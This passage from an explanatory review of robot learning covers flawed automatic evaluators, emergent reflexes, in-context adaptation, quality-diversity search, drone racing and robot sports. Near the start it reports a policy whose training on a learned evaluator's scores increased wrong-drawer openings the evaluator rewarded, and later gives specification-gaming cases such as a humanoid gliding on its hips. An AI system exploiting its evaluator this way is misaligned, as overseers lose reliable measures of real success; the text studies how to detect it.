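This fault carried over to the real arm, unlike a simulator exploit, because a real upper drawer opens just as a simulated one does. Training on real video would probably not have prevented it. When the starting policy ran on the real arm, Robometer gave its wrong-drawer openings an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for its successes.

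### A leg-lift test that never failed anyone

Simple automatic tests can also pass a robot that lacks the skill, even when all their measurements are accurate. Bora's humanoid was supposed to copy a drawn leg-lift, but it passed one such test repeatedly while keeping both feet on the ground.

Training began with a small version of the motion. The software made the motion larger whenever the robot's joint error, averaged over ten joints and the motion's full duration, was below 0.25 radians (about 14°).

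Suppose one joint misses its target by *e* for a fraction ρ of the motion, and write ε for everything else that contributes to the average. With *J* joints, the average error is

ρ*e*/*J* + ε

The hip that should have lifted the leg missed by 59° (1.03 radians). Bora puts ρ at about 0.3, so this miss adds only 0.3 × 1.03 / 10 = 0.031 radians to the average. The recorded average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, about a quarter of the limit.

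If the other errors add 0.035, the hip would have to miss by (0.25 − 0.035) × 10 / 0.3, or about 7.2 radians, before the robot failed the test. That is more than a full turn, which no hip joint can make.

The software enlarged the motion seven times, about as fast as its minimum waiting time allowed, and never blocked an increase. Checking for falls did not help, because a robot that keeps both feet on the ground does not fall. Bora recommends recording how often a promotion test fails a policy, since a test that passes every policy gives no information about skill.

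Bora's replacement test uses the largest error among the joints that should move. It also requires the lifted foot to reach a minimum height and to press on the ground with less than 1 newton for part of the motion. But a stricter test can be impossible to pass. One requirement was that the foot spend 50% of the lift in the air, but at half size even a direct playback of the drawn motion kept it there for only about 30%. Playing back the motion first shows whether a limit is realistic.

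Another measurement was wrong because Bora took it during training, when the software adds random variation to the commands. The foot appeared to reach 61% to 69% of its target height, but without the variation the policy did not lift it at all. The random variation had been tipping the foot onto its toe while it still carried the robot's weight.

### Pushing every robot at the same moment

Bora also tested how well the humanoid kept its balance when pushed. The software started many simulated copies together, waited a fixed time, and pushed them all at once. A sideways push that changed the robot's speed by 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over only 50%. The policy had trained with pushes of up to 0.5 m/s, so the test suggested that it had not learned to withstand pushes of the size it had practised with.

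Because the copies started together and walked with the same rhythm, the push caught them all at the same point in their stride. Some points are much riskier than others, and at a particular point a gentle push may even do more harm than a hard one. An invented example shows the effect:

| When the push arrives | Fall after a gentle push | Fall after a hard push |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the stride | 80% | 50% |
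| Second quarter | 0% | 60% |
| Third quarter | 0% | 70% |
| Last quarter | 0% | 60% |
| Average over the stride | 20% | 60% |

If every push arrives in the first quarter, the gentle push looks more dangerous, even though it is much safer on average. Testing more robots does not help, because they are pushed in the first quarter too. Chance typically shifts the 80% figure by about 7 percentage points with 32 robots and by less than 1 with 3,200, but the larger test still gives about 80% instead of 20%.

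Bora corrected the test by pushing each robot at a random time within one second, which is longer than a full step cycle. A window lasting a whole number of cycles would cover every point in the stride equally. The results, combined over four directions, now made sense:

| Push | Fell while walking | Fell while standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
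| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

The original test had also shown a large difference between pushes from the left and pushes from the right, but this difference disappeared. Separately, the software summarised the results incorrectly. It reported the largest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, which hid the fact that 38% of the robots fell when pushed from another direction.

### Which errors get worse with training

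The push test's error came from the timing, so the test would have given the wrong answer even for a policy that had never trained on it. The mistakes in *FailBench* also occurred without any policy training on the models' verdicts. Engineers can look for such errors by testing the evaluator on cases where they already know the answer.

Robometer made the same error before training, but training the robot on its scores made the robot open the wrong drawer more often. An evaluator's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of its reliability afterwards.

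Bora puts the leg-lift test in this second group, among the errors that optimisation selects for. That seems doubtful, because a test that never rejected a policy cannot have favoured one over another. The drawn motion was impossible, so the foot stayed down, and the test did not detect the failure.

An evaluator can also miss a larger share of failures as a policy improves, even if the policy never trains on the evaluator's verdicts. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm place a cube in a tray while a vision-language model judged a single image from a low camera. Training kept only attempts that had succeeded according to the simulator.

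| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended with the arm still holding the cube above the tray floor | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of those failures that the model accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted failures as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

When the arm holds the cube low, the rim of the tray hides the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the model accepted 148 of 160 failures as successes when the cube was below the rim, and none of 160 when it was above. After training, more of the remaining failures were below the rim. Guan and colleagues warn that a neural network policy might not show this effect, because the arm used a simple scripted controller in which successful and failed attempts shared the same height settings.

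A rising miss rate therefore doesn't prove that a policy is exploiting its evaluator. To find out, engineers can train a second policy on the true outcome, as Luo and colleagues did, and check whether the same failures also become more common in that policy.

Giving an evaluator more information can help. In experiments by Guan and colleagues, a vision-language model chose which attempts to train on. In the setting with the lowest success rate, requiring the model to confirm each success from a second camera raised the final success rate from 75.6% to 94.0%.

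## Reflexes and adaptation that arise from varied training

Varying the simulator's physics during training makes it harder for a policy to depend on a simulator error. Variety can also produce useful skills that no reward term describes. The four-legged robot ANYmal, for example, learned to free a caught foot by lifting it higher on the next step. It had no camera to see the obstacle, and nobody had programmed the response.

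### Learning to walk without seeing the ground

Cameras and laser scanners work badly in snow, water and tall grass. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, therefore wanted a policy that could control a four-legged robot using only joint sensors and a motion sensor. When they trained one directly by reinforcement learning, it did not even learn to balance. They succeeded by splitting the training into two stages.

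In the first stage, they trained a "teacher" policy that receives information no real robot could measure. The simulator gives it the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, which parts of each leg are touching something, and how hard anything is pushing the body. Part of the teacher's network condenses this information into a summary of 64 numbers. The rest combines the summary with the robot's own measurements to choose the next movement.

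The teacher trained on simulated hills, steps and stairs, all of them rigid. As the teacher improved, the software made the terrain more difficult. It favoured terrain that the robot could cross at more than 0.2 m/s in the commanded direction between 50% and 90% of the time.

In the second stage, a "student" policy learned to imitate the teacher without the terrain information. It receives the last two seconds of joint positions and speeds, along with the body's tilt, rotation and velocity. The student walks in the simulator, and at every moment the software works out what the teacher would have done there. Training reduces the sum of two errors:

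(teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's terrain summary − student's summary)²

To make the second error small, the student's network has to infer the ground from the way the legs have been moving.

The student then ran on two generations of the physical robot with no further training. The robots crossed mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water, none of which the simulator contained. Two robots also used the student in four one-hour missions at an underground robotics contest without a failure. Lee and colleagues note that before this work, one could have believed that simulated training was fundamentally limited because simulators could not represent such ground.

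### The foot-trapping reflex

When a front foot hits the face of a step, the physical robot lifts that foot much higher on its next swing. The hind feet also rise higher than usual once the front legs are up. Lee and colleagues measured the greatest height of each foot with a step of 16.8 cm:

| Leg | On flat ground | At the step |
|---|---|---|
| Left front | 12.9 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Right front | 13.6 cm | 18.5 cm |
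| Left hind | 13.5 cm | 16.6 cm |
| Right hind | 9.1 cm | 15.9 cm |

The robot also reacts when an obstacle hits the middle of its shin. A hand-written reflex triggered by a signal from the foot would miss that collision.

Lee and colleagues write that such reflexes "were not specified in any way during training". This is true of the response itself, but they did provide most of what the robot needed to learn it. The reward included a small term for keeping each swinging foot above the surrounding ground. They included steps in the training terrain because steps trap feet, and a hand-written rhythm generator already raised and lowered the legs.

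The reflex probably arose from combining the two training stages. The teacher is given the step's location and gets more reward when it lifts its feet over the step. The student has to produce the same movement, but its first sign of the step is often the collision. To imitate the teacher, it therefore has to treat a sudden stop in the leg's motion as evidence of a step and lift the foot higher next time.

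### Evidence that the reflex uses memory

The collision is over by the time the foot swings again, so a policy that used only its latest measurements would have little evidence of it. Lee and colleagues tested this in simulation by training student policies with memories ranging from 20 milliseconds to two seconds.

Students with longer memories could climb higher steps, but memory length made little difference on smooth slopes. Those with short memories failed especially often when the hind legs reached a step that the front legs had already met. Under a steady sideways push of 50 newtons, the student with two seconds of memory drifted 35.5% less than the one with 20 milliseconds.

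To find out what the student's network had inferred, the researchers trained another network to reconstruct the terrain from the student's internal values, without changing the student. When a front foot hit the step, the estimated height of the ground ahead rose and became less certain. On a wet whiteboard, the estimated friction fell as soon as one foot slipped. It recovered about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground, and the student's memory is also two seconds long.

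This reconstruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the student was explicitly trained to reproduce the teacher's terrain summary. It also doesn't show that the student uses the information. A comparison with students trained without the summary term helps, since they did worse on steps, though about as well on slopes and against pushes.

The researchers also calculated how strongly each past measurement affected the commanded foot height in a recording where the robot's left front foot hit a step at about 2.1 seconds. At 3.4 seconds, as the robot was stepping up, the command still depended heavily on the joint readings from the moment of the collision. This is a single example, but it connects the higher lift to the collision that presumably caused it, which the reconstruction can't do.

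### Why varied physics makes memory worth having

Training can reward a policy for finding out what the ground is like. Suppose, for example, that half of the simulated floors are grippy and half slippery, and the robot can't tell which kind it is on until it moves. Each trial lasts ten seconds. Long strides earn a reward of 10 per second on a grippy floor and nothing on a slippery one, while short strides earn 4 per second on both.

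| Policy | Grippy floor | Slippery floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long strides | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always short strides | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Short strides for one second, then whichever suits the floor | 94 | 40 | 67 |

Training favours policies that test the floor because they earn a higher average return, even though the reward has no term for testing. The best policy needs a memory because it has to retain what it sensed in the first second.

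More generally, write θ for the physics of one simulated copy, *a* for a way of moving, and *R*(*a*, θ) for the return it earns there. Then

max over *a* of average *R*(*a*, θ) ≤ average of max over *a* of *R*(*a*, θ)

The left side is the most reward that one fixed way of moving can get across all the copies. The right side is the reward a robot could get if it knew the physics of each copy in advance. A policy with memory can gain part of the difference, minus the reward it loses while working out the physics.

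Varied training encourages adaptation only when different conditions call for different movements and each condition lasts long enough to identify. Adapting gains nothing if every copy of the simulation has the same physics, or if one way of moving is best in all of them. Memory is also useless if the physics changes so fast that past measurements give no information about the current conditions.

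A policy of this kind changes its behaviour while its weights stay the same, which is called in-context adaptation.

### The hand that turned a Rubik's cube

The best-known experiment on this kind of adaptation appears in OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), which describes a human-like hand that held a cube and turned its faces. A conventional algorithm chose which faces to turn, and the learned policy moved the fingers.

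The policy trained entirely in simulation. At first the simulator used a single value for each physical property, such as the cube's size and mass and the friction of the fingers. Whenever the policy performed well enough, the software widened the range of values. OpenAI calls this automatic domain randomisation.

The researchers expected varied training to produce adaptation, although nobody designed the procedure the network uses to adapt. They reasoned that a network of limited size could not memorise a separate solution for every simulated world, and that no fixed behaviour would work in all of them. The network would therefore have to learn how to adjust to whichever world it was in.

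Wider variation helped the policy to work on the physical hand. In an easier task, the hand had to turn a block to one position after another, up to 50 times, without dropping it. These are the average numbers of successful turns, with ten trials per policy on the real hand:

| Training variation | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
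| Automatic, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, but on the real hand the policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged only a fifth as many turns as the other. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the team had chosen those ranges for an earlier version of the hand and had not updated them. A policy trained with them had averaged 18.8 turns on that earlier version.

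The hand succeeded with the Rubik's cube 60% of the time when the solution needed 15 face turns and 20% of the time when it needed 26, the hardest case. Both rates come from the same ten attempts, which used a cube with built-in sensors that reported its face angles. When the system had to read those angles from cameras, the rates fell to 20% and zero.

The team also interfered with the hand while it worked by putting a rubber glove on it, tying some of its fingers together, covering it with a blanket, and prodding the cube with a pen and a stuffed giraffe. The policy had never trained with these disturbances, and it could still perform most of its movements, though less well than usual. The researchers did not measure how much worse it performed.

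### Measuring the adaptation

Better evidence comes from 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube 50 times. The first flip was the slowest. The time then fell by about 1.6 seconds, to around 4 seconds per flip. The researchers made one of three changes after the tenth flip and again after the thirtieth:

| Change | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Erase the policy's memory | Flips became slower, then sped up again |
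| Change the simulated physics | Flips became slower and drops more likely, then both improved |
| Disable a random joint | Drops became much more likely, then gradually less so |

Erasing the memory is the clearest test because the hand, the cube and the network's weights all stayed the same, so any slowdown must have come from losing what the policy had stored. The slowdown was smaller than at the start of a trial, probably because the cube was already well positioned in the hand.

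The policy never fully adapted when a joint failed partway through a trial. It continued to perform worse than in trials where the joint was broken from the start. The researchers suggest that the policy may have been stuck with its earlier inferences about the hand, or may have needed more time.

The researchers also trained a small separate network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were little better than chance at the start of a trial, but their accuracy later rose above 80%. For the cube's mass, accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%. The memory seems to have kept mostly what mattered for the task, since a larger cube changes every grip, while a small difference in mass matters less.

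On the real hand, the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube after being stuck on one face for a while. The team guessed that it had lost the relevant information from its memory after several seconds without a flip, but they did not test this. If so, a robot that adapts through memory could get worse at a skill while doing something else.

### Whether a controller contains a model of its body

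A robot needs memory for things that differ from one trial to the next. Its body usually stays the same, so a network could store knowledge of the body in its weights and reuse it for every task. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, looked for this knowledge in a simulated four-legged robot.

One policy trained on walking, then turning in place, then hopping up and down, and repeated this cycle many times. Each stage started from the previous stage's final weights. For comparison, other policies trained only on walking for the same number of stages.

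After each stage, they fed the network a standard set of situations and grouped the artificial neurons that tended to be active together. They then matched the groups from before and after each change of task, and scored how well each neuron's pattern of activity and connections was preserved.

In the policies that kept changing tasks, the largest group of neurons was more stable than the rest of the network by an average of 16.9 percentage points across ten training runs. It grew to about 80 of the 150 neurons in the first layer and about 30 of the 150 in the second. In the walking-only policies, the largest group stayed small and was hardly more stable than the rest. The same pattern appeared in networks of several sizes and was clearest in medium-sized ones.

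Jhunjhunwala and colleagues interpret the stable group as a representation of the robot's body, and call it a "self". The experiment shows that switching between tasks leaves part of the network relatively unchanged, but not what that part represents. Gravity, the floor and the format of the sensor readings were also the same in all three tasks, so the stable neurons might be handling any of those. The group was larger in the first layer, which receives the sensor readings directly, as might be expected if the stable neurons were doing general processing of the inputs.

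Changing the body would be a better test. If only the robot's legs became longer, a model of the body should change but a model of gravity should not. Another test would be to switch off the stable neurons and see whether all three behaviours fail, a kind of test that Jhunjhunwala and colleagues leave to future work. The researchers who studied ANYmal and the cube-turning hand had an advantage because they could compare what they read from the network with a known quantity such as friction or cube size.

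### Keeping the best behaviour of every kind

Designers can also search for a variety of behaviours. Ordinary training looks for one policy with the highest return and discards the others. The MAP-Elites algorithm keeps a large collection of behaviours, each the best of its kind found so far.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used it to find gaits for their six-legged robot, including the elbow-walk, so that it could cope with injuries. They sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, rounded to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Six feet with five possible values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 kinds of gait, which form the cells of a six-dimensional grid. The algorithm fills the grid as follows:

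1. Create 400 random controllers, each with 36 adjustable settings. Simulate each one for five seconds and store it in the cell that matches its foot contact. If two land in the same cell, keep the one that travels further.
2. Pick a stored controller at random and copy it, giving each setting a 5% chance of changing to a random value.
3. Simulate the copy, and record how far it travels and how often each foot touches the ground.
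4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it beats the controller already there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after 40 million simulations.

The search compares each gait only with others of the same kind, so it can keep a slow and strange one. That gait can also lead to a better one, because a small change to a good gait of one kind sometimes produces a good gait of another kind. After about two weeks on one computer, the search had found roughly 13,000 gaits, which filled about 83% of the grid.

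### Recovering from a broken leg

The collection gives a damaged robot a list of alternatives. Its software begins with the speeds measured in simulation, although these assume an intact robot. It tries the most promising gait on the physical robot, measures the real speed, and corrects its predictions for that gait and similar ones. Each time, it chooses the gait with the highest value of

predicted speed + 0.05 × uncertainty

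The search stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed the software still predicts for any gait. Suppose the first gait is predicted to reach 0.30 m/s but reaches only 0.05 m/s because it relies on a missing leg. The software lowers its predictions for similar gaits and tries a different kind, which reaches 0.22 m/s. If the highest remaining prediction is 0.24 m/s, the search ends, because 90% of 0.24 is 0.216.

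Cully and colleagues ran this procedure 240 times on the physical robot and compared the results with a standard gait designed by hand. The table shows median speeds:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
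| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

In the four conditions with an unrepaired leg, recovery typically took about a minute and eight trials, and the robot never had to work out which leg had failed. The hand-designed gait was an easy baseline to beat because it could not adapt at all. The researchers also tried a similar search that worked directly on the 36 settings, without the collection, and it did not find a usable gait.

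This adaptation is slower than the cube-turning hand's because the robot has to stop its task and test gaits one at a time. However, it leaves a record of which gaits the robot tried and how well each worked, whereas the hand's adjustments are hidden in the network's memory.

### Filling the cell that should have stayed empty

One of the 15,625 cells was for gaits in which each of the six feet touches the ground 0% of the time. Cully's team expected it to stay empty, but the elbow-walk filled it. Lehman and colleagues add that the measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so foot contact while the robot rolled onto its back didn't count.

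The elbow-walk was found in simulation, and the recovery procedure would probably have rejected it on the physical robot. The camera that measured the robot's speed was mounted on top and gave wildly wrong distances when the robot flipped over. To keep these errors from misleading the search, the software counted any impossible distance as zero.

MAP-Elites also found an unexpected way for a robot arm to grip a small box, in an experiment by Ecarlat and colleagues that Lehman and colleagues describe. The aim was to move the box to as many places on a table as possible. When the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, they expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found a fast sweep that struck the box at an angle that forced the fingers apart, leaving the box firmly in their grip.

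A search for a single behaviour can lead to similar discoveries. In a 1996 experiment, Moriarty and Miikkulainen wanted a simulated arm to reach points in the air, but a bug had disabled its main motor. The arm learned to turn its elbow slowly away from the target and then whip it back, which swung the whole robot round. The researchers investigated only because the search was taking five times as long as before. An unexpected solution is easier to notice with a grid, because it appears in a cell the designers thought would stay empty.

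### A humanoid that slid on its hips

Random changes to a controller work well with 36 settings but poorly with a large neural network. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with reinforcement learning. Their method, PPGA, also fills a grid, which for a simulated humanoid has two dimensions, one for each foot. Foot contact is

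*m* = (number of steps with the foot on the ground) / (total number of steps)

PPGA estimates three changes to its current policy network. One would increase the humanoid's reward, mainly by making it move faster, and the other two would each keep one foot on the ground longer. PPGA then mixes these changes in many proportions, including negative ones, to create new policies for the grid. A negative amount of a foot-contact change reduces the time that foot spends on the ground.

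The best humanoid policy earned about four times as much reward as policies from earlier methods of this type, and matched those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. One of the fast gaits was a jump in which the left foot touched the ground 30% of the time and the right foot 22%.

The humanoid could glide on its hips only because Batra's team had removed the rule that ends a trial when the torso drops too low. Dharna and colleagues explain that this rule saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, if a humanoid walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor, the penalties for thrashing also count against the good steps before it.

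Batra's team told Dharna and colleagues that it had thought a contact value of zero was unreachable, since it would mean the foot never touched the ground. The gliding humanoid reached almost zero with both feet while holding its torso and hands in the air.

A physical humanoid moving this way would scrape its casing along the floor, which the task did not penalize. But the team's belief had been reasonable while the height rule was in force, because a humanoid that must keep its torso high can stand on little except its feet. They had mistaken a consequence of the rule for a fact about walking. Cully's team had made a similar assumption about their six-legged robot, although no rule required it to stay the right way up.

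## New strategies from racing and playing against opponents

A racing drone rewarded for passing gates, rather than for following a set path, can fly a route that nobody planned. Competition also produces unfamiliar behaviour, because each time one player improves, the other faces a new problem.

### Racing without a planned path

A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. Engineers usually split the task between planning software, which works out a path, and a controller, which uses a mathematical model of the drone to calculate the commands that keep it on that path. This approach is called optimal control.

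Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared two such systems with a learned policy. The first, trajectory tracking, spends hours calculating the fastest possible flight, including where the drone should be at every moment, and then penalises any deviation from it. The second, contouring control, also follows a path but can adjust its timing along the way. The learned policy has no path. Its reward at each step is

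(previous distance to the next gate) − (current distance to the next gate) − 0.01 × (rate of rotation)

with an extra 10 for finishing and a penalty of 10 for a collision. Flying away from the gate loses reward, so circling doesn't pay as it did for the simulated cyclist. The formula has no term for speed, but flying fast still pays because discounting makes earlier rewards worth more.

All three systems relied on the same simple model of the drone. The table gives the average lap time and the success rate:

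| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method in the simple simulator when it worked, but it crashed the physical drone immediately after launch. Earlier researchers had made the two planned methods reliable on this track only by flying more slowly, with lap times of 6.12 and 5.8 seconds.

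### Why the objective mattered

Song and colleagues tested whether the learned policy had won simply because reinforcement learning is better at optimising. They trained another policy to follow the planned trajectory. It followed the trajectory less accurately than the conventional controller, and both failed in the realistic simulator. A policy trained on progress through the gates passed every gate in that simulator, even without domain randomisation. Both policies were trained with the same learning algorithm, so the difference in their results came from their objectives.

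The fastest possible flight uses all the available motor power, which leaves none for correcting errors. Suppose a weak battery puts the drone 0.1 seconds behind schedule at 20 m/s. It is then 2 metres behind its planned position and has no spare thrust to catch up. The controller may cut a corner to reduce the gap, causing the drone to hit a gate. With the progress reward, a drone that is late still just has to fly through the next gate. In the simulated comparison, the policy trained with this reward also stayed farther from the edges of the gates.

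A planned trajectory is therefore a proxy for a fast lap, and following it more closely can make the drone crash. Progress through the gates is also a proxy, but it rules out fewer good ways to fly.

Song and colleagues then built a 0.52 kg drone whose motors could produce 12 times its weight in thrust. It reached 108 km/h and completed all 15 laps of a test on the physical track. An old battery slowed it in one run but didn't make it crash.

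### Racing against people

In June 2022, a policy trained for ten minutes in simulation raced three champion drone pilots and recorded the best lap times. It flew a shorter path than they did and passed closer to the edges of the gates. But motion-capture cameras around the arena gave the policy almost perfect information about its drone's position, while the pilots had only video from their drones. Song and colleagues say this partly explains the tight margins at the gates.

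Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) removed the external cameras in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Their drone, Swift, used its own camera and motion sensor, and won 15 of 25 races against the same three pilots. Its best three-lap time was 17.465 seconds, compared with 17.956 for the fastest pilot.

Swift flew some manoeuvres differently from the pilots. In the split S, a tight diving turn, the pilots were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift optimises over a longer stretch of the track, while people plan at most one gate ahead. They did not test this explanation. Swift also turned to face the next gate later than the pilots did, even though its reward included a term for keeping that gate in view.

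Four of Swift's ten losses came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower. Swift had no information about the other drone. It aimed for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

### Drone racing in 2026

Autonomous drones have since beaten people outside the laboratory. A team from Delft University of Technology won an international competition in Abu Dhabi, according to the European Space Agency's July 2025 article *From ESA lab to a historic drone race win*. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's drone, which used one camera and a motion sensor. It reached 100 km/h and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament.

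At the next championship, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone by five heats to four (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). In the last heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. A researcher on the losing team said that changes in lighting can affect the camera, and that air disturbed by another drone can make the team's drone lose control. When four autonomous drones raced together that day, only one finished.

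*Race to Recovery* (October 2026) calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to controlling vehicles at their physical limits, ahead of expert humans and conventional control. The evidence from drones supports this claim better for lap times than for whole races, where recovering from a mistake can decide the result.

### Learning to defend

In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself, so it faces stronger opponents as it improves. An invented example from soccer shows how this can produce a new tactic. The figures are average goals scored minus goals conceded:

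| Tactic | Against an opponent that can't shoot | Against an opponent that can shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Run straight for the ball | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Block the shot first, then go for the ball | 0.5 | 0.4 |

At first, blocking only wastes time. Once the copies have learned to shoot, blocking becomes the better tactic, and training starts to favour it. The hiders' defences in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game developed in a similar way.

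Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used self-play to teach one-against-one soccer to ROBOTIS OP3 humanoids, which have 20 motorised joints. Training took place in simulation, in two stages:

1. One policy learned to get up from the ground, and another learned to score against an untrained opponent.
2. A single new policy learned to imitate both while playing full games. Its opponents were earlier versions of itself, which the software saved during training and picked at random.

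The first stage was necessary. When Haarnoja and colleagues left out the separate skills, the robot either rolled along the ground or concentrated on standing up and never learned to score.

The final policy ran on the physical robots without further training, using motion-capture cameras to locate the players and the ball. In one test, the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds. It succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts on the real pitch and 35 of 50 in simulation.

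The learned player developed several tactics that nobody had programmed. In each of ten simulated trials where a motionless opponent had the ball, the player first walked into the path between the ball and its own goal. When the opponent started away from the ball, the player went straight for the ball. It also took about 30 short steps to approach an opponent in possession, compared with 20 longer ones to reach a loose ball. The designers' reward penalised conceding goals but did not specify how to defend.

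The robot also learned to turn by pivoting on the corner of one foot, which Haarnoja and colleagues say would be hard to program. They compared its movements with the scripted ones available for the OP3:

| Movement | Scripted | Learned, on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s |
| Ball speed from a standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s |
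| Ball speed with a run-up | not tested | 2.77 m/s |

The scripts were an easy baseline because they play back fixed movements without responding to sensors. Haarnoja and colleagues also cite a stronger baseline, optimised controllers that reached a walking speed of 0.45 m/s and a turning speed of 2.01 rad/s in a simulator with unrealistically powerful motors. The learned policy still walked about 27% faster and turned about 42% faster.

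Self-play may not have produced all of these skills. Pivoting on a foot is useful without an opponent, so the robot could have learned it in the first stage. Blocking is better evidence for the effect of self-play, since a player has little reason to defend against an untrained opponent.

### A robot that plays table tennis

Sony AI built the table-tennis robot Ace and described it in *Nature* in April 2026. Nine cameras track the ball's position, and three more units use moving mirrors and telephoto lenses to follow the ball and measure its spin (Sony AI, 2026).

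Ace learns to return the ball through reinforcement learning in simulation. The simulator uses equations for the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket, and learned models correct the equations' errors. A separate search finds fast, high-spin serves, which the team tests on the physical robot. For its 2026 matches, the team varied the simulated toss of the ball during this search, and far fewer serves failed on the real robot.

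Ace faced stronger opponents because the team found better human players. According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), the team added shots from earlier matches, including shots by professionals, to the training data, so each set of matches helped prepare Ace for the next.

A table-tennis match consists of several games, and the two counts are easy to confuse. AESOP Academy (2026) gives the game totals for April 2025:

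| Date | Opponents | Result for Ace |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Five elite amateurs | Won 3 of 5 matches and 7 of 13 games |
| April 2025 | Two professionals | Lost both matches, winning 1 of 7 games |
| December 2025 | Two elite players and two professionals | Beat both elite players and one professional |
| February to April 2026 | Eight professionals | Won at least one match against seven of them |

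Only four of the eight professionals in the last row played with external umpires present. Ace won all its matches against Miyuu Kihara and Miu Hirano, half against Igarashi, and a third against Ryuzaki. Hirano, once ranked fifth in the world among women, thought Ace could reach the women's top ten but only about 50th place among men. Her estimate for the men's ranking may be generous, because Ace won no matches against Ono, whose best ranking among men was 296th.

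### What surprised the players

Ace could return balls that had clipped the net. Such balls change direction suddenly, and Sony AI describes them as rare and hard to simulate. A film on AIhub's page *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) shows Ace adjusting its movement after the ball hits the net. The robot doesn't need a special rule for this if it can track the ball's new path and respond in time. Sony AI does not say in its announcement how many of these balls Ace returned.

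The former Olympic player Kinjiro Nakamura said of one shot that he had never thought it possible. According to Nature Asia, seeing Ace play it made him believe that people could do it too.

Hirano noticed that Ace moved into position early, stopped, and only then hit the ball, which made its shots hard to predict. Before the 2026 matches, the team had added a reward for anticipating the ball's flight and moving early to where Ace would hit it. The difficulty of predicting its shots may have been a side effect.

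### How much of this is superhuman

Song and colleagues describe their drone's control as superhuman, and Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* page credits Ace with "superhuman perception". Winning can reflect better strategy, but it can also reflect better sensors, faster reactions or better equipment:

| System | Sensing | Reaction delay | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues' drone | Motion-capture cameras, while pilots had video | Shorter than the pilots' | Similar or identical drones |
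| Swift | A motion sensor the pilots lacked, but a camera with 30 frames per second against their 120 | 40 ms, against 220 ms | Drones of the same weight, shape and power |
| Ace | Nine cameras and three spin-measuring units | 20 ms, against about 230 ms | A purpose-built robot |

These delays matter at racing speed because a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 1.1 metres in 40 milliseconds and 6.1 metres in 220. Swift also took off 120 milliseconds before the pilots on average, which is about a quarter of the 491-millisecond gap between its best race time and the fastest pilot's.

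The rest of Swift's lead came from flying the shortest line and staying closer to the limits of its motors. This looks like better strategy, though Swift's shorter delay may also have helped by making tight turns safer. A cleaner test would be to delay Swift's sensor readings by another 180 milliseconds, retrain it, and see whether it still flies the same lines and wins.

In table tennis, a ball travelling at 10 m/s crosses the 2.74-metre table in about 270 milliseconds. A person who needs 230 milliseconds to react has to judge most shots from the opponent's stroke, but Ace can track the ball for much longer before starting its return. This could explain how Ace returns balls that hit the net, even if it has no unusual strategy for them.

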